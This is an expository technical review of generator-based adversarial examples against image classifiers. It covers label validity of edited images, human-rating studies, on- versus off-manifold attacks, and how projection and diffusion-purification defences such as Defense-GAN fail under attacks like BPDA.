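Even when images are sampled at random, a generator's mistakes can inflate a classifier's error count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images generated for the digit 5 look like a 6. A classifier that mislabels 0.5% of genuine fives makes about 50 errors on the other 9,900. If it labels the 100 sixes correctly, it disagrees with the requested label about 150 times, and two thirds of these apparent errors come from the generator. If the classifier mislabels only 0.1% of genuine fives, the generator's share rises to 91%. An adversarial search makes this problem worse because it maximises the classifier's loss on the requested label, and a clear 6 raises that loss.

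### Continuous generators and gaps in the data

Suppose that the data are single numbers, and that every valid number lies either between −2 and −1 (class A) or between 1 and 2 (class B). A generator $G$ turns a latent number $z$ into an output $G(z)$. If $G$ is continuous and can output both −1.5 and 1.5, then by the intermediate value theorem it also outputs the invalid number 0 for some $z$ in between, however much data it was trained on. The same holds for any latent space in which a continuous path joins every two codes, because $G$ turns that path into a continuous path of outputs, which must cross the gap to get from one interval to the other.

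The generator can make such outputs rare by crossing the gap quickly. If $z$ is standard normal and $G$ rises from −1 to 1 while $z$ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, only about 0.8% of random codes land in the gap. An adversarial search can still find them easily. A classifier that perfectly separates the two classes has its boundary somewhere in the gap, say at 0. A search that starts at −1.5 and takes small steps until the label changes stops just above 0, at a number that belongs to neither class.

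In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) make a similar argument about probability densities. They assume that each class has its own surface, that these surfaces don't touch, and that every data point is a point on a surface plus random noise. The superlevel set for a threshold $\lambda$ is the set of all points where the density is at least $\lambda$. Their first theorem gives a threshold $\lambda^*$ whose superlevel set contains all the surfaces but keeps the classes in separate pieces. The theorem requires the classes to be more than $2\delta^*$ apart, where $\delta^*$ is the distance beyond which the noise density is below $\lambda^*$.

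Theorem 2 applies to a continuous generator whose latent codes come from a mixture of $n_Z$ normal distributions, and to data with $n_X$ separate pieces. If $n_Z < n_X$, the superlevel sets of the generated and real data at $\lambda^*$ (the regions where each density is at least $\lambda^*$) have different numbers of pieces. By a corollary, some point has a density of at least $\lambda^*$ under the generator but less than $\lambda^*$ under the real data. The generator can therefore produce samples that are rare in the real data.

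Theorem 2 is too strong as worded. Take the two intervals again and add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\lambda^* = 0.05$, $\delta^*$ is about 0.16, so the intervals are easily far enough apart. The noisy data have a positive density everywhere, so mapping each quantile of a single standard normal to the same quantile of the data gives a continuous map that reproduces the data's density exactly. Both superlevel sets therefore have two pieces. But the map's slope in the middle of the gap is about $10^{88}$, which no trained network will reach, so the theorem needs a limit on how steep the generator can be. The intermediate value argument is more useful for an adversarial search because it holds however rare the bad outputs are.

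Jang and colleagues trained invertible generators on three sets of points in the plane: two half-moons, three spirals, and two nested circles. One version of each generator had one fewer normal distribution than there were classes. The "class-aware" version learned each class from its own normal distribution. At a threshold of 0.01, the first version joined classes with bridges of generated points, while the class-aware version generally kept them apart.

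They then moved test points 0.2 away from their surface and searched for the generator output nearest to each moved point, which should have brought the point back. The table gives the average distance between the output found and the original point.

| Data | Fewer distributions than classes | Class-aware | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 | 23% |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 | 29% |
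| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 | 26% |

Jang and colleagues summarise this as a reduction to 30% of the previous error. The number of distributions may not explain the whole reduction, because the class-aware method also started a search within each class, whereas the other method could start in the wrong class and get stuck there. If all the distances use the same scale, leaving the points where they were would have given an error of 0.2. In that case, projection without class information increased the error on all three sets, and class-aware projection increased it on the spirals.

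Class-aware training makes outputs in the gap rare, but it doesn't remove them. The latent space is still the whole plane, and these invertible generators can output any point in the plane. To avoid the gap, a search has to stay close to one of the normal distributions or use a separate generator for each class.

### A slider from "no glasses" to "glasses"

Fader Networks were trained with only the values 0 and 1 for "glasses", but a search can stop at any value. Suppose a pixel on the bridge of the nose is 200 for bare skin and 30 for a dark frame. The generator's output changes continuously with the "glasses" value, so at some value this pixel is 115. If the whole frame fades in like this, the face has half-transparent glasses that no camera would record. The search will return this image if the classifier's first error occurs at that value.

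Continuity alone doesn't prove that the faces in between are unrealistic. To add glasses, the editor could draw a very thin frame and gradually thicken it, or slide the glasses down from the forehead, and every picture along the way would be realistic. The gap argument applies only where the valid edits form separate pieces. Age has no such gap, because people pass through every age between 30 and 60. For an on-off attribute, a simple check is to move the slider from where the search stopped to the nearer trained value and see whether the error is still there.

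### Edits that change the correct label

If an edit turns a 5 into a 6, a classifier that labels the image "6" is right. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) excludes this case by defining an adversarial example as any realistic image $x$ with $o(x) \neq f(x)$, where $o(x)$ is the label people would give it and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label.

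*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) defines adversarial examples without reference to human judgment and searches for the nearest latent code that changes the classifier's prediction. The method encodes an image, tries random codes around the result, and widens the search until the prediction changes. With a perfect classifier, the search would keep widening until it reached a real member of another class or an image that belongs to no class, and would then return that image as an adversarial example.

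Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this worry. For a random forest with 90.5% accuracy on handwritten digits, the nearest code that changed the prediction was 1.24 away on average. For LeNet, a neural network with 98.7% accuracy, it was 1.61 away. They treat the distance as a measure of robustness, which is reasonable, but a longer distance also gives the digit more opportunity to become a different one. In a pilot study with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the pictures made against the random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten, but they weren't asked which digit they saw.

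The edits to photographs of churches and towers are more doubtful. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings, or turned a tree into a tower. If the edited image now contains a tower, the new label is arguably correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large latent changes can change the class. Part of the distance between the original and edited images also comes from their random search, since *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports perceptually smaller changes with a gradient search in latent space.

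Song and colleagues checked whether their generated pictures showed the requested digit. Their generator $g(z, y)$ makes a new picture from a latent code $z$ and a requested class $y$, so there is no original photo to preserve. They produced 1,000 pictures of each digit for each of two classifiers with certified protection against small pixel changes, and kept only pictures that the classifier got wrong. Five paid workers then labelled each picture, and the majority vote decided its label. The workers confirmed the requested digit in 86.6% of pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so around half of the apparent errors on that digit were not classifier errors.

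For images made to attack classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks, workers confirmed the intended label on 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces (labeled male or female). These are good results for 2018, though the majority vote hides some ambiguity. All five workers agreed on only about half of the pictures. If three workers see a 5 and two see a 6, a classifier that answers "6" is counted as wrong, even though two workers gave the same answer.

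The pictures also looked less realistic than real digits. When workers saw an adversarial picture next to a real one, they identified the adversarial one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing. For pixel attacks with similar success rates, they identified it 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues also argue that the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They prove a bound for matrices with independent random entries, in which the average change per output shrinks as the number of outputs grows. A generator turns a few latent numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so they expect the generator to be more stable. The bound is weak evidence for this, because the weights of a trained network aren't independent and the average change per pixel is a poor guide to whether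 the label has changed. For example, closing the lower loop of a 5 to make a 6 might take 10 of the 784 pixels, and even if each went from black to white, the average change would be only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Human checks on generated test images

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, by Riccio and Tonella, gives the clearest evidence that a realistic picture can have the wrong label. It compares five programs that search for test images a classifier gets wrong. Each program started from the digit 5 and produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers. Two people labelled each image or marked it as invalid, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5.

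| Program | What it changes | Handwritten, valid | Handwritten, label kept | House numbers, valid | House numbers, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more strongly | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
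| DeepJanus | Curves that draw the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The assessors found most of Sinvad's house-number images realistic, but few still showed a five. Allowing for disagreements among the assessors, 67 of the 100 images counted as valid, and at most about six were confirmed errors. Checking only realism would have given about ten times as many.

The 9% probably overstates the damage from the latent search. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet people saw a 5 in half of its valid house numbers. The photos are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so many were probably hard to read before any program changed them. Riccio and Tonella report no baseline for unaltered house numbers, which would have settled this, but the gap between 50% and 9% is still large.

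The study also tested two automatic validators, which use a variational autoencoder to judge whether a picture resembles the training data. Their verdicts on validity matched people's 78% of the time. But both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, because they don't check labels. Both also accepted all 20 of its pizza pictures, although people rejected 40% of the ones they agreed on among themselves. One validator rejected all of DeepJanus's house numbers and the other rejected 99%, while people accepted 61%. A validator built from a generative model is a poor check on another generative model, since both may accept the same mistakes.

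Maryam and colleagues used 364 human assessors to compare test images from autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. They report that diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid, label-preserving images on complex datasets. On handwritten digits, the simpler generators were good enough.

More recent studies still find problems with realism. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on 3,000 real photos and 7,000 adversarial images. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. An attack passed if the average rating of how modified its images looked was within 0.2 of the average for real photos, and all six failed. Comparing with real photos from the same dataset is sensible because ordinary ImageNet photos also contain odd lighting and compression artefacts. However, people who notice a modification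 may still accept the label. For example, they may see that somebody has edited a dog's fur and still be sure that it is a dog.

An edit can also lose the object it was supposed to preserve. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) adapts the NatADiff attack to keep a particular object, such as a given teapot, and uses a separate segmentation network to detect it. In three teapot examples, the attack produced the intended wrong label each time but did not preserve the teapot properly. With stronger adversarial guidance, the segmentation network detected the object in both the clean and the attacked image in only 306 of 600 pairs.

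### How the safeguards can fail

Conditioning a generator on a class works well for typical latent codes, but a search looks for unusual ones, which is probably why the requested digit 1 so often came out as something else. Separating the classes more strongly in latent space may not be enough to fix this. In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) added training losses to an autoencoder used to defend a digit classifier. Some of these losses pulled codes of the same digit together and pushed those of other digits away. With the added losses, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 97.3% to as much as 98.8%, but accuracy under an attack on the latent codes fell from 44.4% to between 38.6% and 43.5%. Morlock and Wang note that the decoded attack images resembled other digits, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

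An auxiliary classifier can check that the picture still shows the original class. Song and colleagues add its loss to the search, but they set its weight to zero for handwritten digits, so their results on certified classifiers don't show how well this check works. With a positive weight, the search targets pictures on which two networks disagree, and either could be wrong. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) uses a similar loss in a face editor to keep the target attribute unchanged, and limits the strength of each edit.

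It seems safer to use the second network only after the search, when the optimiser can no longer exploit its weaknesses. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) does this with a surrogate network that removes badly edited regions from the evaluation. However, such a filter also discards real errors that both networks share. When Song and colleagues gave human-approved digits to five other classifiers, the classifiers misread between 4.9% and 22.9% of them. A filter based on any one of these classifiers would have discarded the valid digits it misread.

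A limit on latent distance keeps the search near its starting point, but a short step can change the label if the starting picture is already close to another class. The limit Song and colleagues use is also soft. It penalises the average amount by which the latent numbers move beyond a small allowance. With 100 latent numbers, an allowance of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 100, moving one number by 2.1 adds 2 to the loss. If this raises the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 50%, the attack term falls by 2.3, so the total loss falls and the optimiser accepts the move. A hard limit would prevent this. Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Sinvad doesn't, and Riccio and Tonella think this explains its poor results.

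Human votes are the best of these checks, but what they measure depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues asked whether digits looked handwritten, and the *SemanticAdv* study asked which of two faces looked more reasonable. Neither question tests whether the original label still applies. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asks people about the original label and lets them answer "unsure", which keeps ambiguous pictures visible in the results. Discarding disagreements, as Riccio and Tonella did, removes many of the most doubtful pictures from the count.

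People can check a sample of the images after a search, though they can't check every candidate during it. In *DiffGAN* (2024), three experts judged a sample of the generated images, and the study used their acceptance rate to estimate how many images in each run were valid. If experts accept 170 of 200 randomly chosen images, they would accept about 85% of the whole set, give or take 5 points. Reporting this figure next to the attack's success rate would take little extra work.

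### Separating the named edit from generator artefacts

Even when an edited face is valid, the error may come from blur or a faint pattern introduced by the editor rather than from the added glasses. Several controls can help separate these causes.

The simplest check is to run the classifier on the unedited reconstruction. Maryam and colleagues build this into their search, which stops if the classifier mislabels the first decoded image. *SemanticAdv* ran the same control and found that its networks almost never misclassified reconstructions alone. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with Stable Diffusion, compared the classifier's scores for original and reconstructed images and found changes close to zero, even though the generator reproduced small text poorly.

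Other generators do worse. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) trained classifiers on unedited GAN reconstructions of photos and concluded that the local detail lost in reconstruction contained key information for telling classes apart.

Comparing scores is better than comparing only labels. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points on the original photo and by 0.5 on the reconstruction, then trails by 0.1 after the edit. The reconstruction is still classified correctly, but it accounts for 2.5 of the 3.1 points lost.

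For an instruction-based editor, the equivalent control is an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) ran this control on 500 examples with Qwen-Image-Edit. The model under test changed its answer in 8.0% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 3.6% when it did not. Removing an object had a much larger effect, so editing artefacts alone don't explain the results.

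That study made one edit per picture, whereas an adversarial search tries many and keeps one that changes the answer. If each harmless edit had an independent 3.6% chance of changing the answer, at least one of ten would do so 31% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the answer would tend to change repeatedly on the same borderline pictures. Still, a fair control should make as many attempts as the search.

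The control must also use the same random conditions as the attack. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* generates a clean picture from the same starting noise as each attacked one, with the adversarial guidance switched off. Some of the clean pictures already lacked the requested candle. Without these controls, readers could easily have blamed the attack for the generator's failure.

An unedited reconstruction can't reveal artefacts that appear only with the edit, such as a halo around newly added glasses, but random edits of equal size can help. If the search moved five sliders by a total distance of 2, the control moves the same sliders by the same distance in random directions. If the random edits fool the classifier just as often, the combination the search found doesn't matter much, and the classifier may be reacting to heavily edited pictures. The random edits of Joshi and colleagues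 come close to this control but didn't match the size of the search's edits. With only one slider the control hardly works, because the only edits of equal size are the same edit and its opposite.

A second generator is a stronger test, as two editors are unlikely to leave the same artefacts. If glasses cause the error, glasses from AttGAN should fool the classifier on roughly the same photos as glasses from a Fader Network. Joshi and colleagues used both editors, but they report a separate success rate for each and don't show whether the same photos were misclassified. Both editors were also trained on CelebA, so they may entangle the same attributes, for example by adding wrinkles along with glasses.

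To test whether an error depends on faint patterns, one can blur the edited face slightly, keeping the glasses clearly visible, and classify it again. If the error disappears, it probably depended on fine detail. The original photo should be blurred the same way and classified too, to check that the classifier can handle blurred faces. This test won't catch broader artefacts, such as a change in skin colour across the whole face.

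A real photograph of the same person in similar glasses has no editing artefacts, so if the classifier makes the same mistake on it, artefacts can't be the cause. A single correct classification wouldn't rule out the glasses, though, because the pose and lighting will differ too. Ruling out the glasses would take several photographs with and without them.

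## Errors on and off the manifold, and projection as a defence

When a search in a generator's range finds a valid error, the cause may be an ordinary gap in what the classifier learned, which more training data could fill, or the same weakness that pixel attacks exploit. To find out which, Stutz, Hein and Schiele ran both generator-based and pixel attacks on the same classifiers in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018).

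Their results also suggest defending a classifier by replacing each incoming image with the nearest one a generator can produce. The generator then limits which images reach the classifier, rather than which images the attacker can try. Several teams built such defences, and the ways those defences failed are good evidence of how well a generator's range matches the set of valid images.

### A dataset with a known manifold

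Stutz and colleagues made FONTS, a dataset with a known surface of valid images. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces from Google Fonts, at 28 by 28 pixels. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, with six numbers setting the transformation. For a given letter and typeface, the valid images are exactly the outputs of this program. The program is also differentiable, so it can serve as a generator with no reconstruction error.

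They also used handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces labelled male or female. For these they approximated the surface with a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is a variational autoencoder with an added discriminator that sharpens the output.

Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde x$, made from an image with label $y$, includes a condition on the label:

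$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

Here $p$ is the true data distribution, so the classifier must be wrong while the original label is still the most probable under $p$. This excludes a 5 that the search has turned into a 6. Nobody can compute $p$ for real photographs, so in practice Stutz and colleagues rely on a decoder trained only on fives to produce only fives. This helps but isn't a guarantee, and their examples include an "A" so irregular that they concede it isn't strictly on the manifold.

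The search encodes an image as $z$ and looks for a latent change $\zeta$:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3.$$

This is composition with a hard limit on the search variable. A VAE-GAN code has ten numbers, each of which must stay between −2 and 2 and can move by at most 0.3 in either direction, or 7.5% of its range. The pixel attack could change every pixel by up to 30% of its range.

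### Pixel attacks leave the manifold

For each pixel attack on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image of the same letter in the same typeface, and almost always found the original test image. The distance from the attacked image to the surface was therefore about equal to the size of the attack, so the attack had left the surface almost at a right angle. They found the same on the handwritten digits, where they approximated the surface locally from 50 neighbouring training images.

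Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere along the surface, so the loss is flat in those directions and its gradient must point away from the surface. This fits Mahler and colleagues' result on vehicle pictures, where projecting the gradient onto the surface removed nearly all of it.

The right angle alone is limited evidence, because random noise would also leave the surface at nearly a right angle. The surface for one letter and typeface has six dimensions in a space of 784, so a random change would keep only about $\sqrt{6/784}$, or 9%, of its length along the surface, and projection would remove most of it. But the result does show that pixel attacks don't work mainly by slightly rotating or stretching the letter.

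The latent search also found errors on all four datasets, though Stutz and colleagues describe them as significantly harder to obtain. On FONTS, the changes were rotations and other transformations of the letter. On real data, the search removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the face images weren't very realistic.

### What an on-manifold error says about the classifier

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the latent attack, but hardly affected that of the pixel attack. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization", meaning the ability to label new images from the same source.

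"Essentially" is a bit strong, because test error is an average over random images, whereas an attack looks for the worst image within reach. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of valid images, and these are scattered so evenly that every test image has one nearby. Its test error is 1%, but a perfect latent search succeeds every time. Stutz and colleagues show only that the two measures fall together. Still, the link makes an error found in the generator's range more useful to a developer, because more data of the usual kind is likely to help.

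The finding about pixel attacks has a different weakness. With one type of network, the pixel attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time regardless of test error, so those results could not reveal a moderate effect of accuracy on robustness in either direction.

Stutz and colleagues also responded to a claim by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. In a two-dimensional version of the toy dataset behind that claim, one feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the other varies around 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6. Stutz and colleagues point out that this shift turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so the classifier's new answer is correct.

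They conclude that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, given enough data. On FONTS, training on pixel attacks matched the accuracy of normal training when given 1.5 to 2 times as many images. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a case where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

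### Training on the errors

If on-manifold errors are gaps in learning, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary images. It did so substantially on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit was smaller on handwritten digits and smaller still on clothing and faces, where the VAE-GANs were less faithful. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GAN with rotations, shifts and similar changes chosen to fool the classifier, the benefit returned on digits and clothing. Random changes to the latent code didn't help much, unlike in Wong and Kolter's experiments, where random samples provided most of the benefit.

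The label condition was essential. In another test, Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes and cut the latent limit from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the labels correct. Some images still crossed into another class but kept their old label in the training set. Training on them gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) later extended the comparison to larger images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks on pixel attacks, latent attacks through class-conditional generators, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

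| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| | Pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| | Latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| | Both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| | Latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| | Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

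Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. This was even clearer on handwritten digits, where a network trained on pixel attacks kept 95.5% accuracy under a pixel attack but 15.5% under a latent one. A network trained on latent attacks kept 2.1% under a pixel attack and 96.8% under a latent one. A classifier that passes a search over a generator's range may therefore still fail under tiny pixel changes.

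Training on latent attacks raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by 3.4 points, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, but lowered it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 12.9 points. A poor generator could explain the drop, since the network would then have trained on images with wrong labels or strange artefacts.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, whether or not the network has had adversarial training. But in their own results for networks without adversarial training, the off-manifold pixel attack did slightly better on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. The comparison is also loose, because a limit of 8/255 per pixel and a limit of 0.1 per latent coordinate have no common scale.

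A second experiment is fairer because both attacks had the same limit on pixel distance. One attack could change pictures only along the 500 directions in which training pictures of the class vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second. Changes along the directions of natural variation can be at least as damaging as changes away from them.

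Xiao and colleagues explain why training on pixel attacks offers so little protection here, using normally distributed data and a slightly simplified training problem. Adversarial training acts as if the data varied more than they do. It multiplies the variance $\lambda$ in each direction by

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda} + \frac14},$$

where the constant $L$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $L = 1$, a variance of 4 grows by a factor of about 1.5, and a variance of 0.1 by a factor of about 14. The training mostly prepares the classifier for changes in directions where real data hardly vary, which are roughly the off-manifold ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also defines on- and off-manifold directions by how much the features vary, and links adversarial vulnerability to how well the classes separate on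 the manifold.

### Defense-GAN and the conditions it needs

On FONTS, projecting an attacked letter onto the surface undid the attack. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) do the same in *Defense-GAN*, using a GAN trained on ordinary images. They invert the GAN for each input, taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes, and give the closest output to the classifier. They expect clean images to lie near the GAN's range and adversarial noise to lie outside it, so projection should remove the noise and preserve the image. They also use the distance between the input and its projection to detect attacks.

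On handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 3% and 14%. With Defense-GAN, their accuracy under the same attack was 92% to 99%. Samangouei and colleagues attribute part of this resilience to the difficulty of backpropagating through 200 steps of inversion, but that difficulty would protect the classifiers only until someone found a way around it.

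A perfect version of this defence would need two things. Suppose an attack moves a valid image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. If the range contains $x$, the nearest image in the range is at most $\epsilon$ from the attacked image, and so at most $2\epsilon$ from $x$. The answer is then correct under these conditions:

- **Range condition:** the range matches the valid images, so it contains $x$ and the projected image is a genuine member of some class.
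- **Classifier condition:** the classifier is right on every image in the range.

The classes must also lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, or the nearest valid image could belong to another class.

The FONTS test met the range condition by construction. Stutz and colleagues also fixed the correct letter and typeface during the projection, but a defence couldn't know either. Projection with a GAN has neither advantage, and a continuous GAN with a connected latent space must also generate images in any gaps between the classes.

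### Misclassified images inside the range

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found digits that a GAN can produce, that lie close to a real test image, and that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect projector would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would still get it wrong. They put the accuracy of a perfect Defense-GAN at 0%. If the images still show the original digit, this result contradicts the classifier condition.

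The actual Defense-GAN did better because its imperfect inversion doesn't return exactly the image it receives. Athalye and colleagues therefore needed a second attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time. A projection that reproduces its input more closely can thus be a worse defence, and Samangouei and colleagues had seen a hint of this themselves. Beyond a certain number of inversion steps, accuracy under attack fell because the generator began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

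The second attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient, often one that returns its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues also used BPDA against PixelDefend, which searches near the input for the image that has the highest probability under a generative model. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9% under changes of about 8 levels per pixel.

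Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) finished the attack on Defense-GAN in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, whose 2019 revision responds to these results. They first describe invert-and-classify, a generic defence that rejects an input if its projection is more than $\eta$ away and otherwise classifies the projection. They use it only to develop their attack and don't recommend it. If two inputs are within $\epsilon$ of each other and both pass the check, their projections are at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. The attack therefore searches for two latent codes whose images are that close but produce very different classifier outputs. It reduced the accuracy of invert-and-classify to 0%.

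To attack Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues had to start from a given test image. They searched for a nearby generated image that stays misclassified, on average, after small random displacements. Such an error can persist even when the inversion is slightly inaccurate, and the attack does not have to differentiate through the inversion. The attack reduced accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommend.

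Some of those errors may not be the classifier's fault, because the digit itself may have changed. The limit, as Jalal and colleagues print it, allows a Euclidean distance of $0.0051 \times 784$, or about 4. Turning a 5 into a 6 by whitening 10 pixels is a change of only 3.2. Such a change would contradict the range condition or the required gap between classes, not the classifier condition. I expect this to explain only a minority of the errors, but someone would have to check the images to know.

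Jalal and colleagues then addressed the classifier condition by training on the pairs their attack finds. On handwritten digits, accuracy under pixel changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5 reached 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. Their argument for why this should work has a gap. They reason that if real images lie close to the range, a classifier that answers consistently on the range will also answer consistently on real images. But a classifier can answer differently on a photo and on its close copy in the range, which is what a pixel attack achieves.

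An attacker can also start inside the generator's range. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that adversarial examples made by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no separate perturbation to remove. For example, a projector with a range similar to a face editor's would have little to correct in the editor's output.

### Valid images that projection damages

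Projection can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. *MimicGAN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary inversion finds poor matches for faces that have been rotated, rescaled, cropped or partly masked. The paper also tests projection on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. A network trained on MNIST labelled 81.6% of the USPS digits correctly, but only 61.7% after they were projected onto the range of a GAN trained on MNIST. For a network trained on USPS and tested on MNIST, projection reduced accuracy from 60.3% to 48.2%.

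People wrote all of these digits, so they are valid images, and the damage contradicts the range condition. Part of the damage may come from inversion getting stuck at a poor latent code when the range contains a better match.

MimicGAN places a small extra network $\hat f$ after the generator and optimises the latent codes and network weights to make $\hat f(G(z))$ match the observed image. For a tilted face, $\hat f$ can learn the tilt, so $z$ only has to describe an upright face. Typically, 8 to 10 images with the same corruption are enough. With one image, the method can't separate the corruption from the content. On both digit collections, it raised accuracy, to 83.7% and 63.3%, slightly above the accuracy without projection.

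Better inversion didn't make the defence hold up against an attack that took the GAN into account. On Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier's normal accuracy was 91.5%, Anirudh and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent against the classifier alone. Accuracy was 5.4% without a defence, 69.9% with Defense-GAN and 75.7% with MimicGAN. When the attack also took the GAN into account, accuracy was 26.9% without a defence, 27.3% with Defense-GAN and 31.1% with MimicGAN, give or take 2 to 4 points. Against this second attack, Defense-GAN added practically nothing, and MimicGAN's small lead could be chance.

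*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) removes the separate classifier. It inverts a class-conditional generator and returns the class that produces the image closest to the input. The paper describes the method as robust by construction, but its robustness now depends entirely on the range condition, which must hold for each class separately. If the generator can produce a 6 when conditioned on the label 5, the method can classify a real 6 as a 5.

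### Purification with diffusion models

More recent defences add noise to an input and remove it with a diffusion model before classifying the result. Diff-PGD does the same inside an attack. This process is only loosely a projection, so it doesn't strictly meet the range condition. The defence relies on the denoiser usually returning a plausible picture with the right label.

These defences are hard to evaluate because gradients take a lot of computation and results vary between runs. A weak attack can therefore make a purifier look strong. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers had overestimated the gains, according to later evaluations, and that accuracy under attack was 45.83% in one evaluation.

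*Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. After 100 iterations, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Randomness also makes worst-case figures hard to interpret. If a purifier caused a wrong label by chance in 1% of runs, and a test counted an image as failed after any error, about 63% of images would fail over 100 runs per image without any attack.

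Researchers now usually average the gradient over several random runs. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, uses 20 runs per gradient and reports accuracy under attack on 512 test images. With that many images, the margin of error is up to about 4 percentage points either way, so small differences between purifiers could be due to chance.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined what purifiers do to small changes in their input. The purifiers seldom restored the classifier's original response. More often they smoothed the changes or pushed them in a consistent direction, whereas the projection on FONTS returned the original letter. Diffusion purifiers also altered clean images considerably. This explains why BPDA works less well on them when it assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, but the failure of an attack because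 of a bad approximation is not evidence that the purified images are safe.

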